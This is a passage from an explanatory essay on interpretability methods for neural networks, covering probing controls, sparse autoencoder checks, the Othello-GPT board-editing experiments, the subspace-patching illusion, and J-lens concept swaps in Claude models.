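Gurnee and Tegmark noted that the probe itself could supply the geography if the network had a separate feature for each country and no map. The probe could learn to answer 46 degrees north for the France feature and 25 degrees south for the Australia feature, and would then put every city at the centre of its country. To test this, they trained probes with one country left out at a time. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location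 than it put the place itself. The error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The probes tended to get the left-out country's relative position right and its absolute position wrong. Gurnee and Tegmark regarded this as weak evidence that the network itself has a spatial layout.

Li and colleagues object that word co-occurrence already contains geographic information, so the network need not have learned it. An earlier study, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), probed smaller models for city coordinates, with randomly permuted coordinates as the control. Those models did no better than static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it.

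Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, made the same comparison on Gurnee and Tegmark's own data. He averaged the static vectors of the words in each name and trained the same kind of probe. He also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a static vector for each Wikipedia article, so that Paris in France and Paris in Texas have different ones. On the places and people with such a vector, the results were:

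| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 |
| Article vectors (Wikipedia2Vec) | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 |

No network processed the names in the first two rows. The word vectors contain clues to location that have little to do with maps. For example, the vectors for eastern place names are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while western place names are closer to American universities. The article vectors have an unfair advantage over a language model because they are already matched to the right place, while the model has to work out from the name which Paris is meant.

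Llama-2 is clearly more accurate than GloVe, but most of its advantage comes from putting places in the right country. Predicting the average coordinates of each place's country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. A high R² therefore can't distinguish a detailed map from knowledge of which country each place is in. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.35 for Llama-2 and 0.06 for GloVe.

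Another of Barenholtz's tests gives more support to the idea that Llama-2 has a map. He removed everything in Llama-2's activations that a linear function could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on the rest. The within-country correlation for latitude rose to 0.55, and it was still 0.46 after he also removed what the word vectors could predict. So Llama-2 has some finer geographic information than these vectors contain, though richer word associations might still explain it.

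Barenholtz also held out whole continents, and predictions from every representation were then worse than guessing the average. This counts against a layout that a straight-line rule could extend to new regions, but it doesn't rule out a curved layout, which there is reason to expect.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how such layouts arise. Word-embedding methods choose a vector $w_i$ for each word so that, approximately,

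$$w_i \cdot w_j \approx \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities. For the months, the right-hand side depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. January goes with February about as closely as June goes with July. Twelve points evenly spaced on a circle have dot products with exactly this pattern. Karkada and colleagues proved that the same symmetry for places gives vectors that vary in slow waves across the map, and that a linear probe can combine a few such waves to recover coordinates. They found similar shapes in large language models. The circle of months even survived when they removed all the counts of months occurring together, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also carry the season.

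Even if the layout came from co-occurrence, the network might still use it. Karkada and colleagues themselves cite work in which language models use circular layouts to answer questions such as which month comes five months after November. Gurnee and Tegmark found evidence of use in individual neurons. When they gave Llama-2-7B prompts stating that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19", changing the value of a single neuron changed the decade the model predicted. This shows an effect on one kind of answer, and they conjectured, but did not show, that these representations form part of a causal model used for inference.

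The same baseline is useful for less tangible concepts. Barenholtz found that static vectors could identify the emotion in stories whose writer was told never to name it, because the other words still indicated it. Language models did better than static vectors at separating descriptions of pain from those of other intense experiences, so the baseline doesn't account for all of the models' performance.

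### Information that the network does not need

A probe may be able to decode information that could not have helped a network during training. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with any answer. They then probed the networks for tense, using sentences in the past and present tenses.

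The probes were right 78 to 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For networks trained on mixed tenses, the range was 80 to 83 percent. Each probe was tested on verbs that were not in its training set, so it could not have memorised them.

Much of the information came from the word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to between 61 and 64 percent, but varying the tense in the training data again made almost no difference. In a simpler experiment, a network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter "c" at random, where it had no bearing on the answer, and a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this irrelevant information.

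A control task would not have exposed the problem, because the tense information is in the activations and the probe reads it correctly. Testing whether the network uses that information requires an intervention.

### Sparse autoencoder features

An entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary provides about as much evidence as a probe, although nobody chose its concept in advance. If the twenty texts that activate an entry most are all about France, strong activation probably goes with France, but weaker activation may mean something else. To check how selective the entry is, researchers have to measure what share of the texts that activate it are about France, and what share of texts about France activate it. Even perfect results would show only that the entry, like a good probe, tracks France.

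Language models can write and score these labels automatically. In one scoring method, a model sees a label and several texts with marked words, and must pick the texts where the marked words activated the entry. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this method to Pythia models and to copies with random weights, and found similar scores for the larger models. A random network's activations still carry information about the input word, so the label "the word France" can be accurate for an entry even though the network has learned nothing.

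Heap and colleagues did find that entries in later layers of trained networks depend less on one particular word, whereas in random networks they remain tied to one or a few words. Random baselines also don't always do well. In work on chess that Heap and colleagues cite, sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

A related worry is that the apparent structure comes from the autoencoder, not the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, four types of autoencoder each accounted for 71 percent of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43 percent.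 Nearly all of those were the most common ones.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models while holding parts of the autoencoders at or near random values. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for label quality, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for identifying a concept from a few entries, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits. Some of the restricted versions could still learn a fair amount, since their directions could turn by up to 37 degrees from the random start. But if a score hardly changes under such a restriction, a high value, including for editing, is not good evidence that the autoencoder has found the network's own features.

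### When a probe fails

A probe may fail because it tests for the wrong kind of pattern. One of DIAMOND's later layers encoded the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, but not along a single direction, so Zhang's linear probe had an R² of −0.27 while a nonlinear probe reached 0.91.

The probe may also have used activations from the wrong place. Gurnee and Tegmark predicted the dates of news headlines more accurately from the activation at a full stop added after the headline than from the one at its last word. Pythia's tokenizer splits 97 percent of the names in Barenholtz's data into more than one token. So before the first layer, the activation at the last token of these names reflects only a fragment of the name, and attention has to add information from the earlier tokens.

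A more powerful probe is less likely to miss information in the network but more likely to learn the task itself. A nonlinear probe therefore needs its own control task and random-network baseline. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result can mean more than a positive one, since a network can't use information it doesn't have. That argument requires the information to be absent, and one failed linear probe at one token is far from enough to show this.

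### What probing can support

With good controls, a probe can show that information is available at a particular place in a network and how simple its form is. Comparing the results with probes on the raw input and on a network with random weights can also show that training made the information easier to read, as it did for the ball in Breakout. Comparing layers shows where this happens. In Llama-2, the accuracy of the map rises through roughly the first half of the layers and then levels off.

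Probes can also narrow down the cause of a mistake. If a language model names the wrong country for a city, but a well-controlled probe can decode the right one from the model's activations, then the information was present and later layers either used it incorrectly or didn't use it.

A linear probe gives researchers a specific direction to edit. They have trained probes to read the board from networks that play Othello, and to read words that a language model has not yet written. In both cases, researchers can test whether the network uses this information by editing its activations.

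## The Othello experiments and what editing a representation shows

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello would come to represent the board. It is the best-known attempt to find a representation with a probe and then edit it.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A legal move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs several squares away, so someone who hears only the moves has to keep track of the flips to know the colour of each disc.

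### Training on moves alone

Li and colleagues wrote each game as a list of squares, such as E3, D3, C4, with one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. They trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, from random weights only to predict the next token. Nothing in its design or its data specified that there was a board, that C4 is next to D4, or that discs have colours.

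One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games. On new games, the first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 5.17 percent for the championship version and 93.29 percent for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain the low error rates, because a network trained without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02 percent.

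Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20 percent of squares at every layer, only a little better than on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer had an error of 1.7 percent at the best layer, compared with about 26 percent on an untrained network. They concluded that the network represented the board in a nonlinear form.

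### Changing one square

To test whether the network uses this board, the researchers changed one square partway through the computation. Suppose the probe reads a white disc on E6, and they want a black one. They alter the activation $x$ in small steps that bring the probe's reading $p(x)$ closer to the new board $B'$:

$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

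Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch between the reading and the new board, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. The list of moves and the network's weights stay the same. The researchers repeat the edit at each later layer, then check which moves the network predicts.

In The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, Li compares the Othello model to a crow that hears games through a window and starts calling out legal moves. The players find two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the current position. If they rearrange the seeds and the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement, the crow is evidently using the seeds.

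For each edited board, Li and colleagues took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves. They counted as errors the illegal moves on this list and the legal moves missing from it. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they scored the unedited network's predictions against the new board. Each illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 means that at least 94 percent of the positions had no errors.

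All of these boards could arise in a real game, so the result has another possible explanation. The edit might have produced an activation that the network normally computes for some other list of moves, and the network might have given the moves it had learned to associate with that list. So the researchers made another 1,000 edits that produced boards no legal game can reach, such as a board with two separate groups of discs. The network can't have learned a response to any of these boards as a whole, but it still averaged only 0.06 errors, against 2.59 without the edit.

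This is much better evidence that the network works out legal moves from the squares. But whether a move is legal depends only on the lines of squares that run through it, and those lines can look ordinary even when the whole board is impossible. The result therefore counts against a table of whole games or whole boards, but not against a large collection of rules about short lines of squares.

Li and colleagues also edited the representation of each square in turn and measured how much the probability of a particular move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares with a large effect were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if good moves depend on the whole position.

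In the Othello experiments, the researchers made every edit at the last move and scored only the next prediction. They did not play a further move on the edited board to see whether the network would flip the right discs. The experiments therefore test whether the network uses the board state, but not whether it applies the transition rule.

### "Mine" and "yours"

The use of a nonlinear probe weakened the evidence. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell recalls not being impressed by the first results, because a powerful probe trained directly on board positions could have worked out the board from a compressed version of the move list. The same probe failed on the untrained network, which partly answers this objection, but training might have put the move list into a form that is easier for a probe to use.

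Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had failed because of the original labels, which recorded each disc's colour. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and it represents each disc as "mine" (the current player's) or "yours" (the opponent's). A disc might read +1 along some direction if it is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". A black disc would then read +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, and a white disc would do the reverse. Over a whole game, the two colours would have the same average reading, so a linear probe for colour could not use this direction. A nonlinear probe could still succeed by combining the reading with whose turn it is.

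With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes reached an accuracy of 99.6 percent at the best layer, up from about 75 percent with "black", "white" and "empty". Editing also became much simpler. Nanda and colleagues just added a multiple of the relevant direction to the residual stream at each layer. They also tried erasing discs. The average numbers of errors were:

| Edit | Unedited network | Edit through nonlinear probe | Adding a linear direction |
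|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Baldwin rebuilt the linear probes in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations* (2024) and also reported near-perfect edits. Mitchell and several collaborators tried to disprove the linear result and failed.

Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for discs that the latest move has just flipped, which complicates the picture of a network that first computes the board and then reads off the moves. Subtracting this direction reduced the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49, when scored against a board on which one of those discs had not flipped. Nanda and colleagues treat the direction only as a hint about how the network computes the board. Although flipped discs are the difference between one board and the next, the direction doesn't show that the network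 applies a transition rule after each move, because a transformer with eight layers can't update a board one move at a time through a 60-move game.

In the second half of the game, from about move 30 onwards, the network often got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board. It may have a shortcut for late positions, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. Editing the board representation in late positions still worked, with 0.11 errors against 1.99 without the edit. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the network relies only on the edited representation.

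### A board computed by local rules

In 2024, a group of student researchers examined how Othello-GPT computes the state of the board. They found what looked like many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. Mitchell describes one neuron whose rule is roughly that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are "yours". The neuron does not apply this rule to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The rule can also be wrong, for instance when the disc on B4 is "mine", and other neurons then have to outweigh this one. The students concluded that the network probably has a "bag of heuristics" instead of one compact algorithm.

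Mitchell accepts that the board representation is causal and relevant to the task, but compares it to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions without giving a simple account of their motion. On this view, the network's knowledge is tied to one board because it is a collection of rules about particular squares, such as A4 and B4. Those rules would not help on a ten-by-ten board, where a person who knows the rules of Othello could play straight away.

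One reply is that we should expect to see many local rules even if the network computes the board correctly. A short program can loop over the squares and check the lines through each one. If a machine runs all the checks at once, there is no loop, and an observer sees hundreds of separate checks. Transformers more or less have to work this way, because the early layers at one move can't read the board that the late layers computed at the previous move. The network has to work out each new board largely from the move list and partial results.

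I think the reply refutes the claim that relying on local rules precludes an internal model. Othello-GPT represents states of the board, even if it computes them inelegantly, and later computations use those states to find legal moves. The reply doesn't show that the local rules add up to the exact rule of the game. If they do, their combined result should be correct in every position. If they are only good guesses whose mistakes usually cancel out, errors should cluster in positions that were rare in training. Edits like those of Li and Nanda can't distinguish these possibilities, because in either case changing a square in the model's representation should change the moves it treats as legal.

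### Seven more networks

Most of this evidence comes from a single small network. But Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the same games, from GPT-2 to models with billions of parameters, such as Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, every model made illegal predictions less than 0.1 percent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, between 2.8 and 6.2 percent were illegal. Earlier training on ordinary language didn't help much, and often made the models worse when Othello data was scarce.

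Yuan and Søgaard then compared the models' internal representations. They found the linear map that best aligned two models' final-layer activations on the same games and measured the average cosine similarity, which is 1 if two activations point in the same direction. For random games, the scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.97. In the positions they examined in two of the best models, the token most similar to the predicted move represented a neighbouring square, which suggests that the models had learned something about the board's layout.

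Yuan and Søgaard's study makes it less likely that success at Othello is specific to one architecture, but it is weaker evidence for a shared model of the board than its title suggests. They compared models trained on only 20,000 games, which still made illegal predictions for 24 to 38 percent of random-game moves. The comparison also used final-layer activations, which are close to the output, so two models could look similar because they predict similar moves. The study included no edits, so it can't establish whether the six newer kinds of model use a board in the way Othello-GPT does.

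### When an edit only promotes a word

The rules of Othello determine exactly which predictions should change after an edit. In language model experiments, the expected change is often a single word, which a much simpler explanation may account for.

A transformer scores each word by taking the dot product of the final residual stream with that word's output vector. Because layers only add to the stream, anything a researcher adds halfway through is still there at the end unless a later layer cancels it. Suppose an edit adds 4 units of a direction whose dot product with the output vector for "Beijing" is 0.5. Ignoring a rescaling step, this raises the score for "Beijing" by 2 and multiplies its odds against any unaffected word by about 7, even if no later layer responds to the edit. The researcher may mistake this direct effect on the word's score for evidence that the network has computed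 the capital of China.

This explanation doesn't work for Othello-GPT. Suppose that C4 is "mine", D4 is "yours" and E4 is empty. A move to E4 traps the disc on D4, so it is legal. If a researcher changes D4 to "mine", a move to E4 no longer traps anything along that row, so E4 should disappear from the predictions unless another line makes it legal. If E4 is "mine" and C4 is empty, the same edit to D4 should remove C4 instead. A direction that always promoted or suppressed the same squares couldn't have both effects.

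Researchers can test language models in a similar way by applying one edit to several questions, as Anthropic did when it replaced France with China. Four correct answers from one edit are much stronger evidence than one, but they don't entirely rule out word promotion. The question "What currency does France use?" promotes the names of currencies. If the edit promotes every word associated with China, "yuan" gets both boosts and becomes the top answer, even though the network hasn't looked up China's currency. Researchers can check for this by calculating how much of the edit's effect reaches the output directly and how much passes through later layers. They can also choose tasks like Othello, in which the right answer depends on a combination of facts rather than a sum of associations.

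### What steering, ablation and swaps support

If steering works, later computations, or at least the output scores, are sensitive to the direction. But the network may never use that direction to represent the concept, and a large change along it can also disturb other features.

Ablation tests whether the network needs a direction. One version, amnesic probing, begins with a linear probe for some property, such as part of speech. Researchers remove the directions the probe uses, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe can find the property. If the network's predictions then get worse, it probably relied on something in those directions, though not necessarily on the property itself. Removing enough directions will make predictions worse whatever those directions encode, so researchers should compare the result with removing the same number of random directions.

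A null result from ablation is also hard to interpret. The network may not use the property for that task, or it may have a second copy in a form that linear probes miss.

Swaps give more specific evidence because the output has to change to one particular alternative. The same is true of activation patching, in which researchers copy all or part of an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. For example, they might run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and copy one component's activation into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", random damage is an unlikely explanation. But even if the edit works every time, the copied part may not be where the network stores the landmark's location.

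### The subspace-patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen, using a network with three hidden units. The network takes a number $x$, computes the activation $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second unit plus the third, so its output equals $x$. The first unit tracks the input but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third passes the input to the output.

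An input of 1 gives the activation (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Copying the third unit from the second activation into the first changes the output to 5, as it should. Copying the first or the second unit alone has no effect. But patching along the diagonal between those two units, the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, also changes the output to 5. The two activations differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and produces (3, 2, 1), which gives an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

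The patch works perfectly along a direction that the network doesn't use to carry the signal. It transfers information about the input from the disconnected unit to the dormant unit, which then drives the output through a route that is inactive in normal operation.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model. In one of their sentences, Mary and John go shopping, John hands over some milk, and the model must name the recipient. It normally gives odds of about 33 to 1 in favor of "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Earlier work had traced how attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass the position of the repeated name to heads in later layers. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads but seemed to contribute almost nothing.

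Makelov and colleagues nevertheless searched that MLP for the direction whose patching had the largest effect on the answer. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, to make the model choose the wrong name. The table gives the percentage reduction in the score gap between the names. A reduction of more than 100 percent means that the wrong name scores higher on average.

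| What they patched | Reduction in score gap | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Best direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP has a far larger effect than patching the whole MLP, which should look suspicious. The mechanism is the same as in the toy network. The MLP's activation has 3,072 numbers but its output has only 768, so at least three quarters of the activation's dimensions can't affect anything downstream. A search therefore has plenty of disconnected directions to combine with a dormant one. When the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction, most of the effect disappeared. The direction in the residual stream easily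 passed the same test.

The word "illusion" is debatable. One can also describe the MLP as containing two signals about the names' positions that normally cancel, in which case the patch reveals something real by changing only one of them. In the toy network, the choice between these descriptions is arbitrary, because rotating the axes makes the illusory direction the one that carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues concede this, but reply that in real transformers such cancelling pairs would have to exist in practically every MLP that sits between two communicating components, which they find implausible. I find this convincing, though it is a judgement about plausibility, not a proof.

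The problem extends to editing facts. Makelov and colleagues showed that a small change to a model's weights can alter a fact in its output by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not those weights stored the fact. An edit that makes a model output "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is therefore poor evidence about where the model stores the tower's location. They also cite findings that such edits often fail to change other facts that should change as a result.

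The Othello-GPT result is less exposed to this problem. Nanda and colleagues edited the residual stream, where the illusion is less likely. They also found their directions by training probes to read the board, not by searching for directions that changed the predicted moves. They then tested whether editing along those directions changed the predicted moves as the rules of Othello require.

### When the mapping does the work

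The search that Makelov and colleagues used comes from a broader approach called causal abstraction. Researchers propose an algorithm that the network might implement and look for a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. They change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the two give the same output. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these tests in which the outputs match. If it is high, the researchers conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

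Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this conclusion is empty if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. Under their assumptions, any network that solves a task implements any algorithm that solves it. They assume that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can;
- different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer;
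- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables;
- the network gives the right answers.

The second and third assumptions matter most. Because each input produces a distinct activation, a sufficiently powerful mapping can identify the input from the activation and calculate the algorithm's variables itself. After the researcher changes a variable, the mapping can return an activation that makes the remaining layers give the required answer. The mapping has then carried out the algorithm, and the network has only supplied an identifier for the input and a way to produce outputs.

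This also happens with mappings that researchers can train in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Nonlinear mappings reached 100 percent accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear mappings came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. Restricting the mappings to linear ones therefore kept the test informative.

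Networks seem to store some concepts nonlinearly, so a test that allows only linear mappings would miss them. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping may be. The same dispute arose over powerful probes, and intervening on the representation has not resolved it. The mapping in the proof needs perfect information about the network and its inputs, so Sutter and colleagues call it an extreme form of overfitting. Testing on new examples is sensible but not sufficient, since the mappings trained on random networks were already scored on examples not used in training.

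The move from nonlinear to linear edits strengthens the evidence from Othello. A researcher who alters an activation through a nonlinear probe has much more freedom to create an effect that isn't the network's own than one who adds a single fixed direction.

### Abnormal activations and repair

Edits can also fail, or succeed misleadingly, because they produce activations that the network would never compute. In the toy network, the second unit is always 0 until the patch sets it to 2. Makelov and colleagues saw the same problem in GPT-2. The MLP they patched normally hardly distinguishes the two name orders, but it produced a strong signal after the patch.

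The edits to impossible Othello boards are valuable because they go beyond anything in training, but they do so differently from an oversized push. Each square on an impossible board still has an ordinary value ("mine", "yours" or "empty") and only the combination is new, whereas an oversized push gives a single feature a value it never has. The results also suggest that the edits leave the network working normally, because a network in an abnormal state would be unlikely to list exactly the legal moves for the edited board.

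Later layers may also undo an edit. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the disc on C4 at the fifth layer, but a probe at the next layer already showed the original colour. The colour stopped reverting only after they repeated the edit at further layers. Nanda and colleagues also found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that later layers may still use information written earlier, or that the network compensates, as some language models do by activating backup components when researchers disable the usual ones.

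If Li and colleagues had edited only one layer, they might have concluded that Othello-GPT doesn't use its internal representation of the board. Edits confined to the last layers also failed, because too little computation remained to turn the new board into new moves, even though the probe could detect it. A failed edit is therefore only weak evidence that a model doesn't use a representation, unless researchers have tried several layers and checked with a probe that the change persists.

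### Controls for a convincing edit

Each of these problems suggests a control.

| Possible problem | Control |
|---|---|
| The edit only promotes an output word | Measure its direct effect on word scores, and use tasks where the same edit should have different effects |
| Any edit of that size would do the same | Edit random directions by the same amount |
| The push is abnormally large | Vary its strength, and compare the result with activations from real inputs |
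| The edit opens a dormant route | Remove the disconnected part of the direction and try again |
| The mapping does the computation | Use a simple mapping, and repeat the search on a network with random weights |
| The edit changes other things as well | Test answers that should stay the same |
| Later layers undo the edit | Edit several layers, and probe the layers after them |

Othello-GPT does well on several of these. The scoring covers every legal move, so an edit that disturbed other parts of the board would often cause errors. An online *Case Study* of the original experiment lists further tests that would help: varying the strength of the edit, looking for effects on other outputs, and removing the board representation altogether. The last would be especially useful for late positions, where the network seems to have another way of finding legal moves. None of them would test the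 transition rule. To test that, a researcher would have to change a disc, let the network read one more move, and check whether it flips the discs that the edited board requires.

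## One representation used in many inferences

If a network uses a single representation of France for many purposes, replacing it with the representation of China should change every answer that depends on the country to the right answer for China and leave all other answers the same. The researcher must make exactly the same edit for every question. Otherwise, the researcher could produce the right answers by choosing a different edit for each question.

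The simplest version of this test uses one question that requires an intermediate step the model never writes down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin", although the prompt didn't mention Texas. The researchers split the model's computation into features, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and traced how these influenced one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

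A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer. But the researchers also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin that bypassed the Texas features, so the model used the intermediate step without depending on it entirely. We also can't tell from a single prompt how often models work this way, or whether the model would use the same Texas features to answer other questions about the state.

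### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) extended the test to hundreds of swaps. The study uses the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which assigns a direction to every token in a model's vocabulary.

To find the direction for "spider" at some layer, the researchers ask how a small change to an activation there would affect the model's tendency to say "spider", immediately or later in the text. They start with the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. They calculate how fast each number in the final layer, $L$, changes as each number in $h_{\ell,t}$ changes, both at the same position and at every later position $t'$. The resulting table of rates is a Jacobian matrix. They then average these tables over positions and over a thousand short texts:

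$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{texts and positions } t' \geq t}{\text{average of}} \; \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

Suppose raising one number in the activation by 0.1 raises one number in the final layer by 0.3 in one text and by 0.1 in another. The rates are 3 and 1, and their average is 2. If the rates were 3 and −3, the average would be 0, and the lens would leave out the connection. Averaging therefore keeps effects that are similar across contexts, such as a general tendency to say "spider", and discards effects specific to one text.

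To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$, which estimates what the activation contributes to the final layer. The model's own output matrix $W_U$ then turns the result into a score for every token:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The top-ranked tokens are the words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the direction for one token, called its J-lens vector.

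An older method, the logit lens, applies $W_U$ directly to the activation, as if the remaining layers did nothing. The tuned lens, also older, uses a map trained to predict the model's final output, and it often shows the answer at layers where the model is still computing an intermediate step. In all three Claude models that Gurnee and colleagues tested, swaps along J-lens vectors changed the answer as intended more often than swaps along directions from either older method.

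### J-space and the swap

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so a large enough combination of J-lens vectors could reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define J-space as the set of points reachable by adding positive amounts of at most $k$ J-lens vectors, where $k$ is usually no more than 25. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in this set, and the remainder is the activation minus that component.

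The J-space component never accounts for more than 10 percent of the variance in the activations. Its contents make sense only from roughly 38 to 92 percent of the way through the network. Earlier readouts are mostly noise, and later ones mainly show the next output token.

J-lens vectors overlap, so a swap has to begin by separating the two concepts. Suppose the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (5, 0, 1). The dot product with the ant vector is 3, but only because the vectors overlap. Solving for the two amounts together gives 5 units of spider and none of ant. After the swap there are 5 units of ant, which is (3, 4, 0), and the final 1 is unchanged, so the new activation is (3, 4, 1). In general, if $V$ has the two vectors as its columns, $V^\dagger$ is its pseudoinverse, and $\sigma$ exchanges the two amounts, then

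$$c = V^\dagger h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

### Two-step questions

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answered "8", and the lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the representation of "spider" with that of "ant" at every token position changed the answer to "6".

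In another example, the researchers asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" before the model gave the Chinese word for "big". When the researchers replaced the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long". The model was therefore choosing the Chinese word using directions that the researchers had identified from English tokens. Similar swaps changed a planned rhyme and a choice between two options.

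For a systematic test, the researchers wrote 50 two-step questions and replaced each unspoken intermediate concept with a random one of the same kind. They counted a swap as successful only if the model's top prediction became the correct answer for the new concept. Swaps succeeded in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

These successes would be much weaker evidence if the vector for "ant" already partly encoded "6", because the swap would then insert the answer directly. To check, the researchers also swapped the vectors for the answers and compared the layers at which each kind of swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that later layers still had to compute the answer.

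An arithmetic example is harder to explain by association. Sonnet 4.5 correctly completed "(4+17)*2+7=" with 49, and the lens showed 21 and 42 along the way, as well as the word "doubled". The researchers replaced each in turn:

| Swap | Calculation after the swap | Effect on the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 became the top prediction |
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 became the top prediction |
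| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 became the top prediction |
| 4 or 17 for another number | A different first sum | Almost none |

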